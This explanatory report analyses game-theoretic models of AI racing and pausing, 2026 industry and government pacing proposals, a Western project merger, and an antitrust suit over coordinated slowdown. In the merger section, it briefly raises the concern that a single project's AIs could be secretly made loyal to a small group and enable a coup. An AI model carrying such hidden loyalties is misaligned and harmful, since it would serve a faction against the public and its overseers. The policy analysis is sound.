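Gan calculates what one developer can achieve by limiting the share of its computing power it uses for capability research while two rivals remain free to respond. Without any limit, all three developers use 50% for this research.

| Share used by the restrained developer | Share its rivals then choose | Collective risk | Collective risk if all three adopt the limit |
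|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If only one of three developers accepts a limit, the collective risk falls by 27% to 30% as much as it would if all three did. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own systems. At the strictest limit, its share of the hazard nearly disappears, which alone would lower the collective risk from 75% to 61%. The rest comes from its two rivals, which slow down a little because, with the restrained developer out of contention, each has about an even chance of the prize and slightly less to gain from another month's lead.

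When one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each business is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Cutting the risk from 75% to 57% would still greatly benefit everyone else, but the restrained developer would make nearly all the sacrifice. On Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. The benefit also depends on whether its systems were a separate source of danger. If only the most advanced system were dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, one of three evenly matched developers could stop entirely and the risk would stay at 75%, as long as the others continued at the same speed.

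### When one country slows down alone

A government could bind all its own developers and still face a foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower country that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done.

Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG. The second part fades as the gap closes, so the last stretch is slow. At a constant research speed, the follower catches up after

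ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a at the moment the leader stops.

Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the assumptions that the leader is six months ahead and could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up. These require u to be about 3.9, meaning roughly 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's work. Gan derives this share entirely from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

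Under these assumptions, a leading country that pauses alone for a year and does safety research lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for the year, the risk falls only slightly further, to 27%. A leading country can reduce the risk much more by acting alone than one of three equal companies can, because when the leader pauses, its follower has little new to learn from it. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than a year without losing its lead, whereas both countries could pause together for two years and lower the risk to 7%.

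Other domestic limits do harm when a foreign rival is racing:

| Rule in the leading country | Risk from its own developers, ignoring the rival | Global risk with the rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75% | 80% |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 65% | 97% |
| Research only with older AI models | 68% | 87% |

Both limits slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then has time to nearly catch up and run equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13% to 47% under the ceiling and to 36% under the rule about older models. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole takeoff works better. If the leader always puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety, the global risk is 41%.

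A country that wants to stay ahead can't adopt the very strict common rule that was best for three domestic developers. If it used only 0.06% of its compute for research, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The lowest constant share that keeps the lead until the end is 0.85%, which leaves a global risk of 72% with ordinary safety spending.

These global figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the follower's systems stay dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99% in an unrestricted race, 99% with the ceiling, and 97% with the rule about older models. The finding that these limits backfire therefore depends on that assumption. Without it, they barely reduce the risk, and even a two-year pause by both countries leaves it at 79%.

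### Why a verified pause gets weaker

If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other is secretly carrying on. Gan treats this as a bargain over inspections. He assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI another 4, which the two share equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives each country the following payoffs:

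- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- It cheats and the other never responds: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- Both advance: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- It waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A country will restart if it catches its rival cheating, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, but it may not find out in time.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and a discovery is useful only within a window of w months, before the cheat has drawn level. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The cheat gets 3.2 if nobody finds out and 1.0 otherwise, so cheating doesn't pay if

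1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. But inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can't exceed 0.056 a month. Putting the two conditions together, the agreement works only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

The time a follower would need to close the gap with a secret programme shrinks during the pause, even while everybody complies, because computing power keeps growing. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months after two years. The time needed falls below the 6.9-month limit at month 18.9.

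| Terms of a 36-month pause | Shortest workable window in months | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 | Month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.8 | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. Gan lowers the assumed risk of a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting. With cheaper inspections, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. From then on, too little of the pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the calculation no longer applies.

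At the baseline, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to deter a rational government, which compares its expected payoffs. At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway, out of miscalculation or recklessness, would get away with it about two times in three.

The agreement is harder to sustain between close rivals. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so the pause could never begin at the baseline cost of inspections, though it could at half that cost.

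The dates deserve little trust because Gan had no evidence for the values he assigned to survival and control. He also treats a country as having lost its position once its rival catches up, although in his simulation a leader overtaken during the pause still finishes first. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his takeoff model, in which two racing countries face an 80% risk, the leader would at first rather wait than restart after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

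The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it comes from the growth of computing power. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline agreement would last only until month 10.9. Likewise, a treaty that also limited the number of new chips could last longer. This matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035, because inspections that are good enough in the first year might be far too slow by the fourth.

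### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Financial Express, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which would presumably include ways to verify restraint. Such verification would directly address the problem in Gan's inspection game, but the tools will take time to build, and the statement did not bind the signatories' employers.

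On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He did not want to halt training. The Financial Express describes three steps: independent evaluators with access to companies' safety practices, coordination among the leading companies on safety standards and limits on unchecked development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should pace the frontier and said his company would also give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

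Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary pacing is most fragile during the delay before progress becomes visible, and evaluators inside the companies could shorten that delay. The first step is therefore useful even before anyone agrees on a speed. By itself it wouldn't slow anyone down, and if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, developers will race even if they can see each other's progress perfectly.

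The international step met immediate resistance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In Gan's model, a wider lead makes a pause easier to police because the leader has more time to respond to cheating, but a follower that expects a smaller share of control has less to gain from joining. If the leader would hold 55% of control in a contested race instead of 50%, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

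President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord with six company leaders. The accord's controls and audits are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them, though the text leaves open the possibility that governments might later write them into law.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so even if it were compulsory, developers would have as much reason to hurry as before. It could still help developers who want to pace themselves if rivals could see from the auditors' findings how far each company had got, but it doesn't require companies to publish those findings.

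| Proposal | Who takes part | Effect on speed | What holds participants to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Governments, at the request of AI employees | None until the tools exist | Not yet decided |
| Amodei's three steps | Leading companies, then other countries | Slower gains in capability | Outside evaluators |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No limit | Audits and board oversight, without penalties |
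| Single Western project | All Western developers | Ends the race between companies | Control over one organisation |

### Merging the Western projects

A merger is the most thorough way to make Western developers cooperate, because it leaves no separate companies to break an agreement. Davidson and Hadshar examine how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

They expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project could still compete with each other, and government regulation might restrain separate companies nearly as well. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition, since rival companies examine one another's systems and some publish safety research to look more responsible.

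Merging Western AI projects could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead, giving it more time to slow down when the danger is greatest. But a merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal the technology, or blockade Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. A merged project could also be slower and less inventive than several companies. If its founders had presented it to the public as the way to beat China, politicians might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

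A single project has fewer systems to secure, and more money and government help to secure them. It is also a more attractive target, so attackers might strike sooner and harder. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably protect the models from many thieves but perhaps not from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have even more reason to try. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of better security. If it halved the rate at which a follower learns from the leader, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%.

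Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with comparable systems and little commercial reason to sell its best ones to outsiders. It would probably work closely with the US government, and few independent experts could notice if someone had secretly made its AIs loyal to a small group. They fear these conditions could make a coup easier and, if AI causes explosive growth, lead to a permanent dictatorship. The project's founders could write checks and balances into its rules, or let many companies sell access to its models. But leaders could later abandon such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers to survive.

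Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they stress how unsure they are. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who believed Gan's 75% for a full-speed takeoff could accept everything they say about power and still prefer the merger, provided it would slow the work down. In Gan's model, a single developer with no rival would choose the pace of the common rule, but a government project in a hurry to beat China might not.

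### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through Amodei's essay and the same-day public replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

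The plaintiffs object to a private deal among AI companies to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, and that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or a government agency for rules, or for an antitrust exemption covering particular safety discussions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer also thinks that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through self-serving agreements.

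The plaintiffs would allow a developer to slow down alone, but in Gan's model that achieves only about 27% to 30% of the benefit. They would also allow government rules, which could achieve far more. The suit is therefore largely about who may set a common rule, and a law that limited every developer's speed would resolve the plaintiffs' main objection.

A slowdown might not hurt subscribers as the complaint suggests, because a developer that cuts its research has more computing power left for its customers. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the takeoff by at most a year raises the customers' share of compute from 45% to about 87%, so they would get more service, but from less capable models. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off, apart from their better chance of surviving.

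The plaintiffs will also have to show that an agreement existed. American antitrust law generally treats a deal between competitors differently from parallel decisions by companies that watch each other and expect each other to act alike. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves in this second way, without a deal. But this works only if each company knows what the others will do, and the plaintiffs rely on the kind of statements that create this knowledge as evidence.

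Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption to start. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that he would oppose any exemption because large technology companies could use it to stifle competition. His concern is reasonable, since a common rule would also raise the companies' joint profits. A narrow waiver could reduce that risk by covering safety standards and limits on research while leaving prices and customer service to ordinary competition.

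The White House Accord may run into the same difficulty, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns even though the accord does not limit the speed of research. Guidance from the US Department of Justice offers some protection. Under it, courts are to weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition instead of condemning them outright. Nobody has established whether a shared limit on the speed of research would qualify.
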